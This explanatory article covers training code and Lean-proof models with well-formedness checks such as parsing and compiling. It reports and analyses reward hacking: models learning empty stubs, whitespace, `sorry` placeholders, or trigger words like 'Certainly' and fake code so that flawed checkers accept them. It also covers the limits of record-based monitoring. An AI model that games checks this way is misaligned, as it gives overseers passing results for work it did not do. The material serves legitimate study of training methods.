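# What training filters select for when they check well-formedness but not correctness

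## What well-formedness checks test and how training uses them

Developers who train language models to write code, formal mathematics or structured data need an automatic way to tell good outputs from bad ones, and the most readily available tests often examine only form. These well-formedness checks test whether an output parses, fits a required format, type-checks or compiles, but not whether it is correct, meaning that it does what the person who set the task intended.

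One Python answer to the task "write a function that sorts a list" is `def sort_list(xs): pass`, where `pass` is the instruction to do nothing. The function has a name, an argument and a legal body, so Python compiles it, but given the list [3, 1, 2], it returns nothing. This is a degenerate output, one that passes the check but does nothing useful. The check can also reject an answer with sound logic, since a sorting function with one bracket missing won't compile. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a pipeline for training small code models in several languages, reports that its evaluator scores such an answer as zero "even when the logic is correct".

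### The ladder of checks

Checks of form vary widely in how much they rule out, and parsing rules out the least. A parser checks whether text fits the grammar of a language, so a pass guarantees only that the text is grammatical, and the do-nothing function passes. *CodeForge-MA* runs every training sample through a static checker for its language, such as Python's parser or the C++ compiler Clang in syntax-only mode.

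A format check compares an answer with a template. In *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tell their models to put backquotes around the code so that software can extract it from the surrounding prose. A JSON schema is a stricter template for answers in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It lists the fields an answer must have and what each may hold. If the schema requires a field named "sorted" that holds a list of numbers, a pass guarantees that another program can read the answer. For the input [3, 1, 2], the incorrect answer `{"sorted": [7, 7]}` passes.

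Type checking goes further by verifying that each operation in the program receives the type of value it expects, such as a number, a text, or a list of numbers. If the sorting function must take and return a list of integers, the do-nothing version fails because it returns no list. But a function that returns its input unchanged passes, and so does one that always returns the empty list.

What compilation guarantees depends on the language, and it guarantees much more in Rust than in Python. A Java or Rust compiler checks types and confirms that every name in the program refers to something. A Java compiler still accepts `void sort(int[] a) {}`, though, which leaves the array unchanged. Python's compile step checks much less. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) measures compilability with a standard Python function and notes that the measure covers only syntax, because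 Python does not execute a function's body when it defines the function. A Python sort function that calls an undefined helper therefore compiles.

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of how much compiling helps with solving tasks. Its experiment changed only the sampling, not the models. While the models were writing TypeScript programs, filters blocked those with errors that would prevent compilation, and compile rates rose. On 50 tasks with ten attempts each, the smallest model, Qwen-1.5B, went from 13 tasks solved to 29, but no other model gained more than two. The most likely explanation is that the small model often had a workable idea but got the syntax wrong, whereas the larger models' broken programs were mostly wrong anyway.

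The next check is whether the program runs without an error. The developer executes it on a few inputs and discards it if it crashes or takes too long. A pass shows only that the program finished on those inputs, so the function that returns its input unchanged always passes. *PrivCode++* (2026) gives a rough measure of what this check lets through. Its pipeline first drops synthetic programs that fail to compile or run, then has a separate model describe each remaining program in words and compares the description with the original instruction. The comparison removed a further 5.91% of the synthetic programs. This is not a general error rate, because it depends on how good the describing model is and where the developers set the threshold.

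For some tasks, a program needs to do little more than run. *ExecVerify* (2026) trains models to predict what a given program will do, and any program that runs provides a correct example of its own behaviour, even if it doesn't do what its writer intended. The paper's execution filter cut one set of program-and-input pairs from 239,992 to 201,537.

Unit tests, which run a program and compare its results with expected ones, go beyond well-formedness because they test at least part of the task. Weak tests can still amount to well-formedness checks, as when a test suite accepts an empty solution. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns changes in public code repositories into training tasks and keeps a task only if the known good solution passes the tests and an empty solution fails them.

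### Lean and proof acceptance

The strictest of these checks is proof acceptance, in which a proof assistant accepts a proof as establishing a given formal statement. A proof assistant is software that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which is also a programming language. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that proof assistants are appealing because no mathematician can personally verify every result that new work needs. A formal proof lets others build on a result regardless of who published it or where.

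Proof acceptance belongs on the ladder because checking a proof in Lean is a form of type checking. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type. For example, the Lean tutorial proves the theorem "if p, then if q, then p" with a function that takes a proof of p and a proof of q and returns the proof of p. To check the proof, Lean checks that the function has the type given by the theorem. A small core program, the kernel, "does nothing other than check proof terms".

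This is the same kind of check that accepted the function returning its input unchanged, but types differ in how much they can express. "List of integers" expresses very little about sorting, while a Lean type can express a whole conjecture in number theory. When the type is the statement to be proved, a value of that type is a proof, so acceptance shows that the formal statement has been proved, barring bugs and loopholes that let a bad proof through.

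The Lean reference manual states that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Agreement between a formal statement and the informal task it is meant to express is called faithfulness. For example, suppose the specification for a sorting function, the formal description of what the program must do, requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that returns the empty list for every input meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and Lean will accept a proof of that. The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

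Statements written by mathematicians go wrong in similar ways. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a combinatorics problem whose Lean version had contradictory hypotheses. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was vacuously true and its proof needed no combinatorics. Other errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied exactly from a textbook can change meaning.

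The verification of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how people check that a formal statement is correct when the stakes are high. Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the conjecture, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds: the statement is correct, the code compiles, the theorem proved is exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept the proof. Software checked all but the first, for which the communities relied on a statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Few statements are vetted this carefully. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, set out the four criteria and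 noted that for many AI-generated proofs, including those OpenAI released with about 45% of its 722 mathematics papers that October, nobody had yet run the needed tests systematically.

Lean also has a placeholder keyword, `sorry`, which a user can write in place of a proof. Lean then compiles the file and logs a warning. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Kyle Miller explains that `sorry` invokes an axiom that can prove anything, and that users treat it as an unfinished proof only by convention. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* compares it to TypeScript's `any` type, which turns off type checking for a value. Users can detect `sorry` with a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

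The placeholder `sorry` has a legitimate use in autoformalization, the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. Autoformalization produces statements that nobody has proved yet, and `sorry` lets a developer test whether they compile. A pass guarantees that the statement is grammatical and well-typed, but not that it is true or faithful to the original. *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answered a problem about complex functions with a theorem whose entire content was `False`, followed by `sorry`, and Lean compiled it. A report that a model's Lean output "compiles" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the output contained proofs or placeholders, because compiling with a complete proof is a much stronger test.

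### Three ways a check enters training

The simplest use of a well-formedness check is to clean a dataset once, before training. A filter here is a rule that keeps some outputs for training and discards the rest. Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, ran Python's `compile()` over about 41 million code samples and kept 37 million. A model trained further on the filtered set did better than one trained on the unfiltered set on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems that scores answers with tests. The check improved correctness even though it tests only syntax, plausibly because most of the files come from people who wanted their programs to do something, and nobody wrote them to pass this filter.

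A developer can also apply the check to the model's own outputs. The model writes many answers to each problem, the filter discards the failures, and the developer retrains the model on the rest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training models for mathematics, calls this rejection sampling fine-tuning. Its filter compared final answers with known ones, but a developer without known answers can use the same procedure and check only whether each answer compiles. The samples may come from the base model (the model before the training run) or from the current model as it changes. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments, the two did about equally well early on, and sampling from the current model did better later. Either way, the training reinforces every answer that passes the filter equally.

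Instead of keeping or discarding each output, reinforcement learning gives it a numerical reward and trains the model to increase that reward. Dou and colleagues use a staged reward, which gives partial credit for passing intermediate checks: −1 for a program that fails to compile, −0.6 for one that crashes, −0.3 for one that runs but fails a test, and +1 for one that passes all its tests. Under this reward, a program that does nothing and exits without an error earns more than a serious attempt that crashes.

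Many recent runs turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model writes a group of answers to each question (64 in that report's run), and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate the expected reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves memory by not using this network.

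Suppose the model writes eight sorting functions, the reward is 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise, and two of them compile. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two that compile score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If one of the two is a real sort and the other is the do-nothing function, both get the same +1.7. Once the pass rate, the share of sampled outputs that the check accepts, reaches eight out of eight, every reward equals the average and the rewards no longer change the model, even if none of the eight functions sorts a list.

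The standard version of GRPO adds a KL penalty to the training objective to keep the trained model's output probabilities close to the base model's. The penalty uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and the developer sets its strength. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that runs in rounds and resets the comparison model at the start of each, so the penalty limits drift within a round but not total drift. Some developers omit the penalty: Huang and colleagues drop it to save computation, and *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it for simplicity and to save memory.

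Developers accept the gap between form and correctness because these checks are automatic, take little compute, and need no reference answer. A compiler can check a program written for a problem that nobody has solved. Huang and colleagues trained their autoformalizer on 859 problems without reference translations, while the conventional training they compared it with used 25,200 translated pairs. But their reward also needed a language model to judge whether each translation matched its problem.

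Such a judge takes more compute to run and also makes mistakes, which become more likely as it checks more candidates. The 7-billion-parameter judge that Huang and colleagues used for evaluation rejected 79.68% of deliberately corrupted statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. With eight corrupted candidates for the same problem, the chance that it rejects all of them falls to 16.25%. They therefore used only Lean's compiler to choose which candidate to evaluate. Fujii and colleagues considered a similar tradeoff for their dataset. They decided against scoring every sample with a large language model because it gained less than one point over a filter based on a style checker.

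## What selecting on such a check does in theory

A short formula gives the effect of a single filtering step. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, trained a small language model on Python functions and found that 56% of the functions it wrote compiled. If a developer throws away the other 44%, the probability of finding a particular output x among the rest is

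p(x) = a(x)b(x)/Z

where a(x) is the base model's probability of writing x, b(x) is 1 if x passes the check and 0 if it fails, and Z is the pass rate, here 0.56. Failing outputs drop to zero. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to one again, so every passing output becomes 1/0.56, or about 1.8, times as likely as it was.

Filtering multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, 1/Z, where Z is the base model's pass rate, so the relative probabilities of passing outputs do not change. If the base model writes a do-nothing sorting function twice as often as a working merge sort, the filtered set also contains twice as many do-nothing functions as merge sorts. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2021) proves that the filtered distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of any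 distribution that always satisfies the pass/fail constraint. That divergence is log(1/Z), or 0.84 bits for a pass rate of 56%, so the check contributes less information per output than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, which is 1 bit.

The formula also limits how much accuracy can improve. Let P(C) be the share of the base model's outputs that are correct. If every correct output passes, the filter discards only incorrect ones, and accuracy among the kept outputs is P(C)/Z. Suppose 20% of the functions are correct and 56% compile. Accuracy then rises to 0.20/0.56 = 35.7%, and the other 64.3% of the kept functions compile but are wrong. Running the same filter again changes nothing, because all the kept functions pass. The gain is small when nearly everything passes the check. With a pass rate of 95%, accuracy would rise only from 20% to 21.1%. The gain is also smaller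 if the check rejects some correct outputs, as a strict format check may, and accuracy falls if it rejects correct outputs at a higher rate than incorrect ones.

This calculation applies to one task at a time. When a developer pools the kept outputs from many tasks, the mix of tasks also shifts. With ten attempts at each of two tasks, one with a 90% pass rate and one with 10%, the training set contains about nine examples of the easier task and one of the harder.

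### Short outputs pass more often

Longer outputs have more places for a mistake. Suppose each token (the word fragments that language models write) has a 1% chance of containing an error that stops the program from compiling, independently of the others. A 20-token program then has a 0.99^20, or 82%, chance of compiling, and a 200-token program has a 0.99^200, or 13%, chance. If the base model writes equal numbers of each, short programs make up 86% of what the filter keeps. The filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two programs that compile, but it removes far more of the long programs than the short ones.

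This can make the next model worse even though the filter improves the data. Suppose the 20-token programs are never correct and the 200-token programs are correct whenever they compile. Then 6.7% of the base model's programs are correct, compared with 14.1% of the programs in the filtered data. A model trained on that data will attempt a long program only 14% of the time. If it still makes errors at the old rate of 1% per token, its accuracy falls to 1.9%. To match the accuracy of the filtered data, it has to make fewer errors as well as copy the new mix of lengths.

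A similar bias appears in practice, although real errors are not independent. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training a model on 1,000 reasoning traces with training it on only the 421 that reached the correct answer. The filter disproportionately removed long attempts at hard problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model trained on all the traces scored 50.0% and the one trained on the filtered set scored 43.3%. The filter tested final answers rather than form, and some of the difference in scores may come from the smaller training set.

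### Repeated filtering and the stub

In a hypothetical example, 1% of a model's outputs are stubs, meaning empty functions that always compile. The other 99% are real attempts at the task, and 60% of those compile. The pass rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 60.4%, so one filtering step raises the stubs' share from 1% to 0.01/0.604, or 1.7%.

Suppose the developer trains the model on the kept outputs, samples again, filters again and repeats. As long as only 60% of real attempts pass, each round multiplies the ratio of stubs to real attempts by 1/0.6. The ratio starts at 1 to 99 and reaches about 1 to 1 after nine rounds. By then the overall pass rate has risen from 60% to 80%. If a third of the real attempts are correct throughout, overall accuracy has fallen from 33% to 17%.

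If the model learns from the filtered data to write code that compiles, the filter favors the stub less. After any number of rounds, the stub's odds equal its starting odds divided by the product of the real attempts' pass rates in those rounds. If the real attempts' failure rate halves each round, from 40% to 20% to 10% and so on, that product levels off at about 0.39 and the stub's share never exceeds 2.5%.

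| Rounds of filtering | Stub's share if real attempts always pass 60% of the time | Stub's share if their failure rate halves each round | Stub's share if the model copies the filtered data exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 9 | 50.1% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 18 | 99.0% | 2.5% | 1.7% |

The last column follows from a general result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies a loop in which a selector picks one of several samples, favouring those with higher reward, and the next model trains on the picks. It proves that the loop converges to the starting model restricted to its highest-reward outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The proof assumes the model can reproduce the selected data exactly.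 With a pass/fail reward, the end point is p(x) again, so the stub stops at 1.7%.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a linear regression model that generates new data points from its current estimate, with fresh noise each round. A verifier accepts points close enough to the predictions of its own estimate, which may be wrong, and the model refits to the accepted points. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the model converges to the verifier's estimate instead of the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the end point. Early rounds can still help, because filtering removes some of the noise in an estimate made from little real data, but with a biased verifier the gains level off and may reverse.

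The two results differ because the regression still produces points that fail after every round of retraining, so selection never stops. The same is true of the stub example with a fixed 60% pass rate. The comparison with code is loose, since a compiler contains no estimate of the right program. The nearest equivalent to the verifier's centre is probably the code the model can write that is least likely to fail, such as short, simple code.

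*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in performance in experiments that used a learned reward model as the filter and the same number of samples each round. When the number of samples increased from round to round, the performance curves were smoother and mostly upward.

Mixing in older data also limits drift. Ferbach and colleagues showed that if a fixed share of each round's training data comes from a reference source, such as the starting model, the KL divergence from that reference stays bounded. The average reward still ends up above its starting value. In the stub example, if half of each round's data consists of unfiltered outputs from the base model, the stub settles at 2.8%, even when real attempts never improve. If the share is only a fifth, it settles at 51%.

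### Three objectives for the same check

The simplest objective for reinforcement learning on such a check is the pass rate alone. Any model whose outputs always pass is then optimal, whether it solves every task or answers every task with the same empty function. The optimal model that training moves toward depends on the starting model and the details of the updates.

With a KL penalty added, only one model is optimal. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) gives the known solution, in which each output's probability is proportional to a(x)e^(b(x)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Passing outputs all gain the same factor, e^(1/β), over failing ones, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the base model. Starting from a pass rate of 56%, the optimal pass rate is 90% when β is 0.5 and over 99.99% when β is 0.1. As β shrinks towards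 zero, the solution approaches p(x), the same distribution that filtering produces. In the stub example, the optimal share of stubs does not exceed 1.7% at any positive β.

At β = 0 the penalty disappears and the tie returns, so developers who drop the penalty lose the guarantee about relative probabilities. A very weak penalty may not help much in practice either. Kruszewski and colleagues explain that training with the penalty amounts to minimizing the "reverse" KL divergence, which punishes a model heavily for outputs that the target excludes but only lightly for omitting some that it includes. A model that has not reached the optimum can therefore score well while concentrating on a few passing outputs.

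Ferbach and colleagues found that when the selector chooses from a very large number of samples, t rounds of selecting and retraining give the same model as one optimization with a KL penalty of strength 1/t. More rounds are therefore equivalent to a weaker penalty.

A third option is to train the model to match p(x) directly. The training method in Khalifa and colleagues' paper minimizes the "forward" KL divergence, which grows large when the model gives too little probability to outputs that the target includes. In one version of the update, each sampled output gets a weight of p(x)/π(x) − 1, where π(x) is its probability under the current model. If the stub's target share is 1.7% but the model now writes it 10% of the time, its weight is 0.017/0.10 − 1 = −0.83, so the update makes the stub less likely even though it passes the check. With a plain pass/fail reward, the stub would still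 get a reward of 1, however common it had become.

Kruszewski and colleagues show that rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains on a fixed set of filtered base-model samples, is a special case of forward matching. Its drawback is that the model may keep some probability on outputs that fail. They built a family of methods between forward matching and reward maximization and tested it on proving theorems in Lean. Versions near forward matching proved the most theorems with 256 attempts at each, while versions near reward maximization succeeded most often on a single attempt.

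Including the base model's probability in the reward has a different effect from matching p(x). Korbak and colleagues point out that if the reward is a(x)b(x), the best policy is to write the single most probable passing output every time. The next section describes their training experiment comparing this reward, the plain compile reward and direct matching.

If 35.7% of the base model's compiling functions are correct, even a model that reproduces p(x) exactly is correct only 35.7% of the time.

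### When the rewards stop teaching

A GRPO group teaches nothing if all its outputs pass or all fail. Let p now stand for the pass rate on a task, and K for the number of outputs in a group. If the outputs are independent, the probability that a group contains both passes and failures is

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

The chance that a group of eight outputs contains both passes and failures is 99% when the pass rate is 50%, but only 8% when the pass rate is 99%. Pass rates on compile checks quickly become high if the base model already writes mostly legal code. From then on, most groups contribute nothing to training because all their outputs receive the same reward.

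Using a pass rate averaged over tasks underestimates how many groups are uniform, with every answer right or every answer wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training a model on school mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers. The base model's accuracy was about 25%. If every problem had that pass rate, 32% of groups would be expected to be uniform, but 69% were. The share was higher because most problems were either far too hard for the model or easy for it.

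The proposed remedy is to give every pass +1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group scores. Accuracy after training was 28.4% with a version of GRPO and 73.8% with these fixed rewards. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, at 81.7% against 85.8%. Fixed rewards let the model learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, which helps when the reward measures correctness. They don't help with a compile check that every program passes, because working and broken programs then get the same reward.

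In groups with both passes and failures, the rarer result gets the larger weight. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a weight of +√((1−p)/p) for each pass and −√(p/(1−p)) for each failure, where p is the share of the group that passed. If seven of eight programs compile, each of the seven gets +0.38 and the other gets −2.65. Late in training, when most programs compile, the largest single update is therefore against the occasional one that doesn't. If long, ambitious programs fail more often, they receive most of these penalties.

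### Checks that accept wrong answers

A proof that training raises the pass rate does not show that it improves accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that repeated GRPO updates on any pass/fail reward converge to a higher pass rate than the reference model's. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the check accepts, including wrong answers.

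The best-developed theory of imperfect checks is more optimistic, but it assumes random errors. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a check by J, the probability that it accepts a correct output minus the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. In their model of GRPO, accuracy climbs towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. Errors that leave J positive only slow learning. The derivation assumes very small updates, averages out sampling noise and leaves out the KL penalty. In experiments on Python tasks with randomly flipped rewards, the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as the model predicts.

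The compile check from the start of this section accepts all correct functions and 45% of incorrect ones, so J is 0.55. The theory's prediction of near-perfect accuracy at this J doesn't apply here, because Rad and colleagues assume that every incorrect output has a 45% chance of passing each time it is generated. Incorrect outputs then receive less reward on average than correct ones and disappear over training. A compiler, however, returns the same result for the same program every time, so a wrong program that compiles always receives the same full reward as a correct one.

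The same mathematics can describe the stub if real attempts take the place of correct outputs. Real attempts pass 60% of the time and the stub always passes, so J is −0.4 and the stub eventually takes over. It spreads slowly at first because, in Rad and colleagues' equations, an output's growth depends on how common it already is. The stub's odds grow about 30 times faster, in proportional terms, at a 50% share than at 1%. Repeated filtering with a fixed pass rate multiplies the odds by the same factor each round, so a rare stub spreads more easily under that process.

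The equations also predict that, among outputs that always pass, GRPO without a KL penalty increases the share of the most common kind until it dominates. This could favour a stub even over real solutions that always pass, since a model may write the stub the same way every time but spread its real solutions over many approaches. The prediction depends on how one groups outputs into kinds, and Rad and colleagues derived it for correct solutions, not stubs.

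Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse errors that do not vary from one attempt to the next. They assume a fixed check that accepts every correct output and some incorrect ones, and an idealized training process that follows the exact gradient of the pass rate. Their main result is a condition for when accepted errors grow as a share of all accepted outputs:

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0

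G stands for correct outputs, H for accepted errors and N for rejected outputs. Each s is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of that group, and q is the current share of errors among accepted outputs. The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. With a compile check, shortening programs might be such a change, because it avoids syntax errors but also brings the output closer to a stub. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The condition describes only one moment in training, and a sufficiently negative first term can make the share of errors fall.

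Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not enough to detect the problem. The check assigns the same rewards whether all the accepted outputs are correct or half of them are wrong, so the outputs, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both cases. No monitor that relies only on this record can distinguish the two cases, and no adjustment based only on the record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without risking a loss of correct outputs. Someone who reads the programs and notices that they are empty adds information about correctness. In the paper's language-model experiments, a correction based on such audits of some outputs reversed a run in which the reward was rising and correctness was falling.

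The harm depends on which wrong outputs the check accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. One accepted any answer containing "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but their accuracy stalled. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and the models learned to write fake code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker, compared with 85.6% with an accurate one.

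Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by how often the base model produces the rewarded pattern and whether outputs with that pattern tend to be correct. A common pattern causes collapse if those outputs tend to be wrong and a plateau if they tend to be right. A rare pattern whose outputs tend to be wrong usually fades, because correct outputs are also rewarded and displace it. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. For a compile check, this suggests looking at how often the base model writes stubs before training, as well as the overall share of compiling programs that are wrong.

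Using an accurate checker on one training step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm in the plateau cases, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step.

Training does not always make the wrong answers that a check accepts more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models with real, incomplete unit tests for short Python problems. The share of reward going to programs that passed the weak tests but failed stronger ones fell slightly in one family and stayed flat in the other two. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on separate problems. Unit tests reject far more wrong programs than a compiler does, and these models apparently found no simple pattern that reliably passed them. With a compile check, such a pattern is available from the start, because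 a stub passes for any task.

Across the 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi conclude that harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can find and repeat outputs that the check wrongly accepts. They also note that Rad and colleagues' analysis of random errors under GRPO has no counterpart for errors that a model can learn to exploit. Moya and colleagues analyze such errors, but for direct maximization of the pass rate, without GRPO's comparison within groups. No formula yet predicts from a compiler's error rate and a base model whether a GRPO run will drift towards stubs.

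## Experiments that reward code for compiling

Korbak and colleagues compared three ways of training the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, to write code that compiles. They first trained it on 713,000 Python functions from GitHub, each under 128 tokens long. All of these functions compiled, but only 56% of the functions the model then wrote did.

They trained three copies of this base model further, each for 250 updates with 2,048 samples per update. One copy received a reward of 1 for every function that compiled and 0 for the rest. Another received a(x)b(x), which is the base model's probability of writing the function if it compiles and 0 if it doesn't. For the remaining copy they used KL-DPG, the method from Khalifa and colleagues' paper that trains a model to match p(x), the base model's distribution after filtering. Here is one function from each:

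```python
# Reward for compiling
def get(self):
    return self.handler.identifier

# Reward for compiling, multiplied by base-model probability
def set_OwnerId(self, OwnerId):
    self.add_query_param('OwnerId', OwnerId)

# KL-DPG
def expand(self, text):
    value.strip()
    return extract_cseq(text)
```

The plain compile reward raised the compile rate quickly, but most functions shrank to a single line. Their syntax trees, which show how a parser breaks a program into parts, had far fewer nodes, so the functions contained less logic. This fits the earlier arithmetic on length, since a short function has fewer places for a syntax error. Two standard diversity measures also improved, apparently because short functions repeat fewer words, so a developer who tracked only those measures and the compile rate would have missed the problem.

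Most of the samples in the paper fetch a value or call another function, so the trained model did not simply learn to write empty functions. It did write `pass` as the whole body of one function when given the name `generate_samples_with_prompt`. But the base model had also written `pass` in two of its three samples for names starting with `close`, and there are too few samples to tell whether training made stubs more common.

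With a(x)b(x) as the reward, the compile rate stayed flat for a while and then jumped to 100%. The early rewards were probably too small to have much effect, because the base model gives any particular function a tiny probability. By the time the rate reached 100%, the model wrote the `set_OwnerId` function above every time, which matches the theory for this reward. When Korbak and colleagues supplied the start of a function name, the same model wrote varied functions again, and some of them failed to compile.

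KL-DPG raised the compile rate while keeping most of the base model's diversity, and its functions were only slightly shorter and simpler. The model also became slightly better at predicting human-written functions it had not seen in training. Some of its samples still failed to compile, a known drawback of matching p(x) this way.

The experiment gave the models no task, so it measured how simple and varied the functions were, not whether they were correct. The `expand` function, for example, compiles but uses a variable, `value`, that it never defines. The comparison also left out the most common safeguard, a compile reward with a KL penalty.

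### Blank strings and code that already compiles

*Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a KL penalty and gave its model real tasks. The system, CompCoder, either completes a Python function whose last 25 to 45 tokens are missing or writes a whole function from a description. It starts from CodeGPT, a version of GPT-2 further trained on code.

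Wang and colleagues noticed two easy ways to pass the compiler check. A string of blanks compiles, so a model can answer any description with whitespace. In the completion task, the given code and the model's addition are compiled as one program, so if the given code already compiles, the model only has to avoid breaking it. For example, if the missing line is `return total` and the lines before it compile, adding nothing passes even though the function no longer returns its result. They warn that reinforcement learning readily exploits such loopholes.

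Their basic reward was +1 for compiling and −1 for failing. They changed the setup in several ways:

- An output made only of whitespace counted as a failure.
- The model had to write a minimum number of tokens. For completion this equalled the number removed, and for whole functions it was 96, when the human-written versions had 128 to 170.
- A KL penalty lowered the reward for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which they updated as training went on.
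- Between rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on human-written code again.

They also added a small classifier trained to predict whether an output would compile. After training, the system generated several candidates and returned the one the classifier rated most likely to compile.

The compile rate rose from 46.84% to 94.48% on the completion task with 25 tokens missing, and from 70.3% to 96.2% for whole functions. On the completion task, reinforcement learning alone raised the rate to 76.48%, and adding classifier training raised it to 83.14%. Choosing among candidates, which does not change the model, added the last 11 points.

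To check that the code had not degenerated, Wang and colleagues measured edit similarity, which is higher when fewer single-character changes would turn the output into the original code. On the completion task, it rose only from 64.47 to 64.53. This is good evidence against blanks and filler, which would have lowered the score. It is much weaker evidence of correctness, because one wrong character can break a function while barely changing its similarity score. Wang and colleagues also write that compiling cannot guarantee correct code. Their ablations, which remove parts of the system to see what each contributes, don't separate the whitespace rule, the minimum length and the KL penalty, so it is unclear which mattered most.

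In a similar experiment, *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) also counted exact matches. It trained CodeT5, a 220-million-parameter code model, to fill in the last 25 tokens of Python functions. The reward combined whether the code compiled with a KL penalty and two scores for structural similarity to the original code. The compile rate rose from 52.14% to 97.68%, or about 2,280 more completions in a test set of 5,000 functions. The share of completions identical to the original rose from 42.61% to 42.63%, or one more completion.

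All the original functions compile, so every exact match does too. The share of compiling completions that were exact matches fell from 82% before training to 44% afterwards. Some of the others may also be correct, but without tests nobody can say how many. Even so, for this model, compiling had become much weaker evidence that a completion was right.

Shojaee and colleagues credit the KL penalty for the absence of short, arbitrary code. The similarity scores probably helped too, since an empty answer shares little structure with the original. In their experiments on translating between programming languages, the compile rate for Python to C rose from 70.81% to 95.80%, but CodeBLEU, a score for similarity to a reference translation, fell from 56.83 to 52.15. C had the least training data of the languages. For most other language pairs, CodeBLEU stayed level or improved.

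### Partial credit for compiling and running

For problems that come with tests, Shojaee and colleagues used the same staged reward as Dou and colleagues, described earlier: −1 for a compile error, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for failing any test and +1 for passing them all. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a larger CodeT5 model solved 1.30% of problems on the first attempt before this training and 1.74% after.

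One reason to reward the lower steps is that a weak model almost never reaches the top one. If 1.3% of its answers are correct, about 90% of groups of eight answers contain no correct program. A reward only for passing all the tests gives GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups, while a staged reward still separates programs that run from those that don't.

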